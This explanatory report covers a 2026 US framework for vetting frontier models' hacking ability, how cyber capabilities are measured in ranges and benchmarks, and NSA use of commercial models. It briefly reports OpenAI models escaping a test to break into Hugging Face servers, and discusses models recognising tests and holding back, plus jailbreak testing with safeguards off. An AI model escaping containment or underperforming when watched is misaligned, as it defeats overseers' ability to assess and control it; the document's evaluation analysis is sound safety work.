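The deadline for the benchmarks and the framework was 1 August. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been completed on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. The official would not discuss the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. The statement did not establish whether the classified benchmarks were also ready.

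A staff-level meeting followed on Tuesday 4 August. Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, and the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, also listed Google. The news site Semafor reported that morning that leading developers, including the three that had commented on the draft, had not yet seen details of the final version. They expected it to mirror the evaluations the government was already carrying out.

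Accounts differ on whether the document was final. Forlini said the companies were reviewing a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the work was finished. A White House official had told CBS News the day before that it was finished, and the government's later court list dates the document 31 July. Most likely the text was final but the practical arrangements were not. On 9 September a White House official told Axios that the administration was still working with industry on implementation. Sources in the same report said companies still did not know basic things, such as how to approach the government and who would review their models.

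The definition of a covered frontier model was also in question. The order designates models by their hacking ability, measured against a classified threshold. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One source said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a covered model.

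These two definitions could be consistent if the framework gives companies a rough description and the NSA keeps the exact threshold secret. A developer could use the description to decide whether to contact the government, which would then apply the threshold. But a smaller company would have to guess whether the description covers its model, and "national security risks" could include much more than hacking.

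The framework also lacks a process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before their release, according to Axios. One such incident occurred in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that starts when a model is nearly finished would come too late for an accident like that one.

### The exemption for open-weight models

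The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework does, according to people who discussed it with several news organisations. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it would not apply to open-weight or open-source models. Axios' sources described a clause stating that nothing in the framework should restrict open models once they are released.

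The White House does not appear to have explained this exemption on the record, though officials have said why they like open models. On the day of the briefing, Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth". According to Nextgov's report of the speech, the administration's general case is that open models can cost less, help academic researchers, and let a company or government use AI without sending its secrets to a provider. The administration also argues that American open models could become a global standard if other countries build on them. Cairncross also said that a conventional regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

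Industry had a chance to argue for the exemption. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also develops open models, sent staff to the briefing. The week before, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department helps lead the framework's design. There is no public evidence that Huang asked for the exemption.

Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American closed ones, which makes the choice look less risky. A voluntary American programme could also do little about Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two Chinese model families, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration has considered other tools for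 Chinese models, such as trade restrictions and a public advisory against them from the NSA and the national cyber director's office.

The framework exempts American open-weight models, for which a review before release would matter most. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or switch it off. In June, Anthropic suspended two models worldwide within 90 minutes of a government directive. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because thousands of people may already have copies and any of them can remove the safeguards. It also cannot give partners a head start after publication, since attackers get the model on the same day as everyone else. The NSA can still test an open model after its parameters are published, but by then it can only warn people.

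The reported definition could widen this gap over time. The standard for "state of the art" rises as better models come out, but an older model can still do just as much damage to an unpatched hospital network. An open model released next year might hack as well as a closed model that the government restricted this year and still not count as state of the art. Given the four-month lag that CAISI found for GLM-5.2, this could happen soon.

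The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Officials do not appear to have publicly announced such an extension since.

### Has anyone published the framework?

The full text of the framework does not seem to have been published or leaked. Officials presented the final version at the August meeting but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so even the companies involved are largely relying on memory, according to Axios. All the details above about storage, access logs and open models are therefore second-hand. Several were reported by more than one news organisation, which makes them more reliable, but those organisations may all have spoken to the same few attendees.

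Officials told companies at the meeting that they would hold a public event about the framework later in August, Semafor reported. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. Later that month, Trump and six companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this separate document, which covers independent audits and companies' internal controls. It does not contain the rules for government access.

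The order makes the benchmarking process classified and lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not say the framework must be classified. On 3 August the White House official treated the framework as unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy relied on this difference when it requested the framework's text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people demand federal records. It did not ask for the benchmarks or the threshold.

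On 30 October, the government refused to release records on the testing framework. According to Bot Mutiny, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not release any part of them. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

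The government cited several exemptions in the law for the framework itself, including the one for national security. That exemption covers properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may mix classified and unclassified passages and the official was being imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of 6 November.

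## How can a model's hacking ability be measured?

The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so outsiders do not know which tasks they contain or how officials score them. The methods below come from tests published by other organisations, mainly CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the NSA's may differ. For instance, the agency could build copies of real secret networks, or compare a model with foreign hackers whose work it has watched. It still has to decide what tasks to set, how much help to give the model and how many tries to allow, and those decisions can greatly change the result.

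### Questions and puzzles

The simplest test is a list of questions about computer security. The tester checks the model's answers against an answer key or asks an expert to mark them, and the score is the share of correct answers. Question lists are cheap and quick, but a model that can explain a flaw may not be able to exploit it, and the questions and answers may have been in its training data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "chat-based probing" as an early stage of the institute's work, which began in 2023. The cyber tests that CAISI now lists in its reports include no question lists.

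In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness. The model gets a description of the task, some software tools and a limited budget, and it scores if it retrieves the flag. Scoring is easy because nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. CAISI built its own set from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform at Arizona State University. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of them, Mythos Preview 65.6% and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 39.3%.

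These challenges mostly test one skill at a time, and it is clear from the start that there is a weakness to find. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticises them for being too simple and for poorly representing defenders' monitoring.

The best models are also starting to solve every challenge in some tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on two groups of isolated challenges, on which the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. On a third group, which tested whether the models could avoid detection, the two scored 52% and 51%. A single average across the three groups would have hidden the fact that the newer model was no better at avoiding detection.

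### Flaws in real software

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 real, recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can (code that takes advantage of the flaw). The scoring software checks for 16 signs of progress, from minor effects to full control. CAISI reports that Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of these signs, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%.

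A score that includes partial credit can overstate a model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32%, about half of Mythos Preview's score. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

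ExploitBench also doesn't test whether a model can find the flaw, because the patch shows it where to look. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, tests this in its Cyber Weapon Index. In the easy version, the model looks for flaws that testers have planted in a small part of a program. In the hard version, it has to find undiscovered flaws in a large part, without seeing the source code. Testers know how many flaws they planted, so they can count the ones the model missed. They can't do this in the hard version, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a real program contains. Someone also has to confirm each flaw the model reports.

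### Whole attacks in a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a person or an AI model can attempt an attack without harming real systems. The model gets a starting point and a goal, and must work out the steps between them. Testers record whether it reached the goal and often how far it got. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) distinguishes ranges from separate puzzles because a model in a range has to plan a long operation across connected machines. In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in half of that benchmark's range challenges.

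AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The network was an easy target. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, its designers had left a route through it, and the model started with access to it. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not conclude the same about well-defended ones. On a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in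 the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial part, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also given this version to its partners. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview" despite their different results, so an official's assessment of the April version would not have covered the one partners were using in May.

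By July other developers had caught up with the April result. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, whose maker was about to publish its parameters, finished it in 1 of 10 attempts.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that a good evaluation should show which parts of an attack a model can and cannot perform, as well as how often it succeeds. It also criticises existing tests of what happens after a break-in for using small networks and fixed routes. The Last Ones partly shows what a model can and cannot do because it counts steps, but a defender can't tell from an average of 22 steps which step stopped the model.

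### The Zero Energy result

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit its own way through a network that experts have checked for weaknesses, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

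AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off and no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

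Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range, which is a different task from completing it.

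According to Thesis9, AISI saw the models go beyond known methods by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This matters for a threshold because a model that can only repeat known attacks adds less to what a competent intruder can already do.

But a setup error made the network easier to attack than its designers intended, by giving the models too much access to internal systems at the start. The models had no login details, but AISI accepts that they effectively began with an attacker's foothold in the network. The Last Ones also begins inside the network, so neither result measures how well a model breaks in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

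Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of what the models can do in a network like this one. It is less clear that they would do as well against a company whose security staff could lock them out halfway through.

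Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not succeed against "fully hardened targets". This appears to conflict with AISI's conclusion, since AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. Both can be right if Irregular's targets were tougher, if Irregular gave the model less time, or if AISI's setup error explains the different results. "Hardened" has no agreed meaning, which is a problem for any threshold that relies on the word.

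The June executive order allows the government 30 days of access. According to Constantin, AISI needed only four days in November to run the attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. But 30 days would not be nearly enough to build a new range for a model too capable for the old one, so the NSA needs to have its tests ready before a developer contacts it.

### How CAISI turns many tests into one score

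Different tests can rank the same models differently, so CAISI combines them with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then sets the scale so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

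In its May evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model at 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10 to the power of 460/400). If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The scores cover five subjects, including mathematics and science. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI also fitted a separate scale for hacking alone.

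The method assumes that a single number can describe ability, so that a better model is better at everything. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 do not fit this assumption well. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench to GPT-5.5's 40.7%, but it did slightly worse on capture-the-flag challenges, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. A single score does not show that difference. Its reliability also depends on the tests behind it, and UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3's hacking score a wider margin of error because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

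CAISI takes some care to make models comparable. It downloads the open-weight models it tests and runs them on its own servers, then repeats some of the developers' published tests to check that it has set the models up properly. It chose its tests before seeing DeepSeek's results, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did poorly.

### What moves a score

Safeguards make the most obvious difference to a model's score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If testers leave the safeguards on, a low score may reflect either a lack of hacking ability or the model's refusals. Testers have to switch the safeguards off to find out what someone who stole the model, or a determined user, could get it to do.

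Testers may not be able to switch off all of a model's safeguards. CAISI distinguishes system-level safeguards, such as filters that a company runs around a model, from refusals trained into the model itself. For its July assessment, it tested American models with the filters disabled but the refusals in place, so its scores may understate what the models could do. Refusals also depend on wording. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on 10 ExploitBench tasks, which did not mention a malicious purpose.

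A model's score also depends on the instructions and software used with it. On its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by GLM-5.2's developer, which mostly told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. Prompts probably affect hacking scores too, though the effect could be larger or smaller. To make comparisons fair, CAISI gives models the same simple agent program, which lets them use tools and see the results, but a hacker could build a program better suited to the job. Stormbreaker, a test system supported by the US Department of Energy, lets users change one element at a time, such as the prompt or the tools, and measure the effect. It can also make a task progressively harder until the model fails.

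A model's results can depend on its computing budget, which often appears only in a footnote. Testers count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In its April tests, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A failure therefore means that the model did not succeed on that budget. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens on its harder capture-the-flag challenges, whereas CAISI allowed one million, counted by a formula that gives less weight to text the model reads than to text it writes, so the two bodies' percentages are not comparable.

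Even scores from the same body can change from one report to the next. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3, dated two weeks later, listed GLM-5.2 at 24% and did not explain the change. The difference is small, but it would be enough to move a model across a strict threshold.

Active defenders could lower a score considerably. The Last Ones doesn't penalize a model for making noise, but in a real company one careless step might get it thrown out. AISI wrote in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and a real-time response to attacks, but Zero Energy still lacked the people to respond. Irregular's figure of about 52% for evasion gives a rough idea of how much active defenders could matter, although it came from isolated challenges.

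A model may also recognise that it is being tested, since a company network without a single real employee is a fairly strong clue. It might then hold back, or take risks that it would avoid on a live network. Holding back is the worse problem for officials, because they would approve a model that was more dangerous than its score indicated. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, or make the range more lifelike and see whether the score changes, but neither check is conclusive. The NCSC, which reviewed Zero Energy's design, acknowledged in an interview with BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, that testing has "clear scientific limitations", partly because test environments always differ from real ones.

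### What ten runs can prove

An AI model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task and count the successes. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its estimated success rate is 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 55% could also produce that result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for such counts, gives a 95% range of about 11% to 60% for the true rate.

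Mythos Preview's result in April matched that invented example. The newer version succeeded in 6 out of 10 attempts in May, which gives an interval of about 31% to 83% and overlaps heavily with the older version's. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. AISI had better evidence of progress from the second cyber range, which the newer version finished three times and the older one never finished.

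If a model fails all 10 runs of a test, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 26%. At a rate of 26%, ten straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time (0.74 multiplied by itself ten times). To rule out a rate of 5% with the same confidence, testers would need 59 failures in a row. On a range where each run takes two days and costs $400, 59 runs would cost nearly $24,000 and take about four months if done one at a time.

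GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above about 78%, at the same level of confidence. This estimate applies only to Zero Energy, which had a setup error and no defenders. More runs would narrow the range but would not show how the model would do on a different network.

Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model has a 5% chance of success per run, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. So it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 runs. If each run cost $100, an invented figure, the 50 runs would cost $5,000.

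The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and often they are not. If a model always breaks into 1 network in 20 and never into the other 19, its average success rate is also 5%, but 50 attempts on one randomly chosen network still give it only a 5% chance of getting in. Real defenders may also notice the first few failed attempts and block later ones. The 92% is a better guide for a criminal who attacks many small companies and doesn't mind which one he gets into than for a spy who wants one particular network.

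### Where to put the threshold

Outsiders do not know whether the NSA's director has defined the official threshold by a score, a list of tasks or something else. OpenAI, for example, has published a definition under which a model is "Critical" for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets without human help. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI says that its Zero Energy results support the rating.

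This definition sets an absolute level of ability, whether or not a rival model can already reach it. The alternative is to measure what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. A good argument for this alternative is that holding back a closed model does little if anyone can download an open one that hacks equally well.

It can be hard to establish how much hacking ability a new model adds, as the case of Mythos Preview shows. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Mythos Preview showed no improvement over GPT-5.5 on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges but a large one on ExploitBench. An official using a threshold based on improvement would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on the test.

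A gain rule can also miss steady progress. Suppose a model is covered only if it scores at least 10 points more than the best model on sale, and each new release gains 8. After five releases, the newest model scores 40 points more than the model on sale at the start, yet none of the five was covered. Officials could avoid this by comparing every new model with the tools of a fixed date, say June 2026, but that would in effect be an absolute threshold again.

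Officials also have to decide how many successes are enough. The table gives the chance that a model would pass each of two hypothetical thresholds in a test of 10 independent runs.

| Model's true success rate | Counts if it succeeds at least once | Counts if it succeeds at least five times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Less than 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 15% |
| 60% | More than 99.9% | 83% |

The first rule suits officials who worry about attackers with the time and money to keep trying. But a model with a 5% success rate has close to an even chance of passing the threshold, and an unlucky developer might reasonably ask for a retest. The second rule tests for reliable ability, but in about one test out of six it would miss a model that succeeds 60% of the time. More runs would make both rules less erratic. They would also make the first rule's threshold easier to pass, so "at least once" means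 little unless officials fix the number of tries.

Any rule officials choose will become outdated. If they had decided in April 2026 to count any model that finished The Last Ones at least once in 10 attempts, one model would have qualified. By July, at least four fairly ordinary commercial products would have qualified, along with the open-weight Kimi K3. By December, frontier models were beating a much harder range.

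Officials could then raise the threshold to a success on Zero Energy, which would keep the list of covered models short enough for the government to examine each one properly. But a new model that could do everything Mythos Preview did in April would no longer be covered, as with the framework's reported "state of the art" standard. Evidence that defenders had caught up would be a better reason to raise the threshold, but the tests described here measure only the attacker's ability.

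### What secrecy gains and costs

A secret test is harder to train for. Once a test is public, its tasks and solutions can end up in a new model's training data, and the model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of the launch, the same model scored 39.0% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because newer flaws may be harder. But the 100% overstates how well the model would do on flaws it has never seen.

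CAISI saw something similar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which includes private tests, it looked eight months behind. CAISI does not accuse DeepSeek of training on the public tests, and a developer can produce the same gap without cheating by reporting only its best results. NIST seems to be moving further towards private testing. In July it announced an evaluation programme that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

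Secrecy also limits how the NSA can run a test. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company might be able to read the tasks, so the agency would need a copy of the model on government computers or a firm agreement that the developer won't read them.

Outsiders cannot repeat a classified test. Readers can allow for Zero Energy's setup error because AISI disclosed it, and because both of GLM-5.2's ExploitBench scores are public, they can see that the score changed. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified range, only people with clearance could find it, and a developer might learn that its model was "covered" without being able to show that the test was faulty. Outside researchers also could not tell whether the agency had tested with safeguards on, or whether it had allowed 10 attempts or 100.

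The NSA could publish some of this without revealing the tasks. For PortBench, a programming test, CAISI keeps the tasks private but describes what they involve and reports each model's score with a margin of error. Publishing the number of runs, the budget and the safeguard settings for a hacking test would help outsiders a good deal in judging how far to trust a result, while giving attackers very little useful information.

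## How does the NSA use commercial models, and what was it told to adopt?

The NSA was already using an Anthropic model in April 2026, according to unnamed sources, about seven weeks before the White House issued the adoption memorandum on 5 June. The memorandum directed the NSA and other security agencies to get more frontier models, faster and from more companies. It also ordered a second kind of testing, for AI systems that the government wants to use itself.

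### What the memorandum orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Its policy's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under adoption, agencies have to identify work that AI could improve, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff "without delay". Under adaptation, they start with commercial or open-source products from "diverse suppliers". If they can't use a commercial product for security or mission reasons, they may customise a model or build their own.

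Assurance means that a system must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change. People can shape a steerable system's behaviour to suit their objectives, and they can monitor and correct a controllable one. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, this means in practice that the system should be secure, and that people should test it before deployment, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off the moment it goes wrong.

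Agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can block or disable a system that American forces depend on, or change it substantially without the government's approval. They can do this through "contractual clauses or other means". But a contract that forbids a company to switch off a model on its own servers doesn't remove the company's ability to do so. Taken literally, the requirement favours copies on government computers. The government can also interrupt access itself. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer Anthropic model because of White House limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

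The accountability pillar forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

Several of the memorandum's practical orders name the NSA's director. He and other officials must partner with willing companies, through the agency's AI Security Center (since renamed), to protect advanced AI from theft, including "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The government might share intelligence about threats, run joint exercises that attack a company's AI systems, help vet its employees or improve security at its data centres.

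These partnerships give the NSA a reason to talk to developers besides buying models or measuring the models' hacking ability, and some of the conversations Kosiba mentioned may have been about the partnerships. A team that helps a company guard an unreleased model could also learn a good deal about it. The executive order calls for confidentiality terms when a developer shares a model for testing, but the memorandum's passage on partnerships includes none.

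Under what the memorandum calls his "National Manager authorities", the director also has to help start exchanges through which agencies can share data and models across separately secured networks. If one agency adapted a model to translate a rare dialect, for example, another could use it without repeating the work. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a separate policy that month designated him national manager for national security systems, the networks that carry the government's classified, military and intelligence work.

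### Which deadlines did officials meet?

The memorandum gave officials 90 days for some tasks and 120 for others. The table lists all the 90-day tasks and the 120-day tasks that most concern the NSA.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Officials responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | The secretary of war |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
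| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | None named |
| 3 September | Plan more computing power, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director, with the NSA's director and others |
| 3 October | Speed up purchasing from several suppliers | The secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence arms |
| 3 October | Form partnerships to protect developers | The secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director |
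| 3 October | Start the data and model exchanges | The same four officials |
| 3 October | Develop baseline security practices for AI | The director of national intelligence, the secretary of war and the NSA's director |
| 3 October | Submit standard test methods | The secretary of war, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence |

Officials don't seem to have publicly announced any of the items due on 3 September. They may still have met the deadline, since the annex is classified and they could have finished the computing plan without publishing it. The lack of an announcement about the weapons directive is more surprising, because the Pentagon published earlier versions. The update may have been difficult. Tan (2026) wrote in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

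It is unclear whether officials met the October deadlines. Much of the work is internal, and the test methods only had to reach the science adviser and the national cyber director by then. The methods are to be published only after those two review them, and only "where appropriate". The NSA issued guidance about AI incidents in October, but its press release doesn't describe the guidance as a product of the memorandum.

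### Testing for use and testing for danger

Under both directives the NSA's director has a part in testing AI, but officials are trying to find out different things.

| | June executive order | Adoption memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| What officials want to know | Whether a model hacks well enough to need early scrutiny | Whether a system is reliable and secure enough for government use |
| What they test | A model, before its release | The system an agency wants to use, before and during its use |
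| Role of the NSA's director | Determines the classified threshold | Submits standard test methods to the White House |
| What great hacking skill means | The early-access terms apply | Perhaps a more useful product, if people can control it |

A model that turns recorded speech into text and can't hack wouldn't need testing under the executive order, but it would need careful testing under the memorandum, because an analyst might act on a sentence the speaker never said. A model that is very good at hacking but occasionally attacks the wrong machine could easily be a covered frontier model, yet an agency should reject it as uncontrollable.

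The two kinds of test could also lead to opposite judgments of a model's safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code is safer to release to the public. The same refusals would make it less useful to an NSA team that hacks foreign networks, and testers might mark it down as hard to steer. The agency could reasonably want strong safeguards in the public version of a model and none in its own copy.

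The memorandum calls for standard methods of "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. The methods must also cover "sustainment", so testing continues after an agency starts using a system. Earlier tests may no longer apply if a supplier updates the model or staff start using it for work that nobody tested it on.

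The planned AI test range would be a place to do some of this for "national security use cases", if Congress funds it. The range could also host the executive order's hacking tests, but the memorandum doesn't connect the two.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the assurance standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and lists independent evaluation among those means. Agencies ordered to adopt models "without delay" have more reason to test them leniently than an evaluator outside the agency would.

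### What the NSA does with Mythos

Axios, citing two unnamed sources, first reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to later reports, the agency was using it to look for security holes in both American and foreign networks.

The best-known claim about American networks comes second-hand from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In June he relayed a remark by the NSA's director, Gen. Rudd, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ...", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026). *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US official described the episode as a red-team test,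 in which people attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, rather than an outside breach.

The remark is alarming but hard to interpret. "Almost all" could mean almost all of the systems in one exercise or almost all that the government owns, and the first is much more likely. It is also unclear how much access the model had at the start and how much help people gave it. If the account is roughly right, it explains why the agency wanted to keep the model. Senior NSA officials argued that weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder to find and patch without Mythos, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

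The evidence on foreign networks comes mostly from the same article, and it is ambiguous. In one passage, current and former officials describe tests of how well Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. The NSA could run such tests on copies rather than the real networks. In another passage, officials say the agency is using the model on an "experimental" basis to look for potential weaknesses in networks from China and Russia to North Korea and Iran, which sounds more like scouting real targets. DiMolfetta, summarising the article in August, gave the milder reading that the NSA was evaluating how well Mythos can find such weaknesses.

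The Financial Times had also reported that Anthropic engineers were at the NSA. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, it isn't clear whether they are involved in active operations. No named official appears to have said publicly that the agency has used Mythos to break into a foreign network. But one recently departed senior official told the Times that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament", which suggests that officials valued it for attack as well as defence.

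### Other models and other work

Much less is known about the NSA's use of other companies' models. DiMolfetta reported that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to federal customers in August, a month after their public release, through a FedRAMP-authorised service. FedRAMP is the government's security approval scheme for cloud services that handle unclassified information, so the offer doesn't put GPT-5.6 on the NSA's secret networks. The agency hasn't said whether it uses the service.

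An unnamed official told the Times that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. If so, approval doesn't always take long. But the claim was about the Pentagon, and the article doesn't specify which kind of network the model runs on or whether the NSA can use it.

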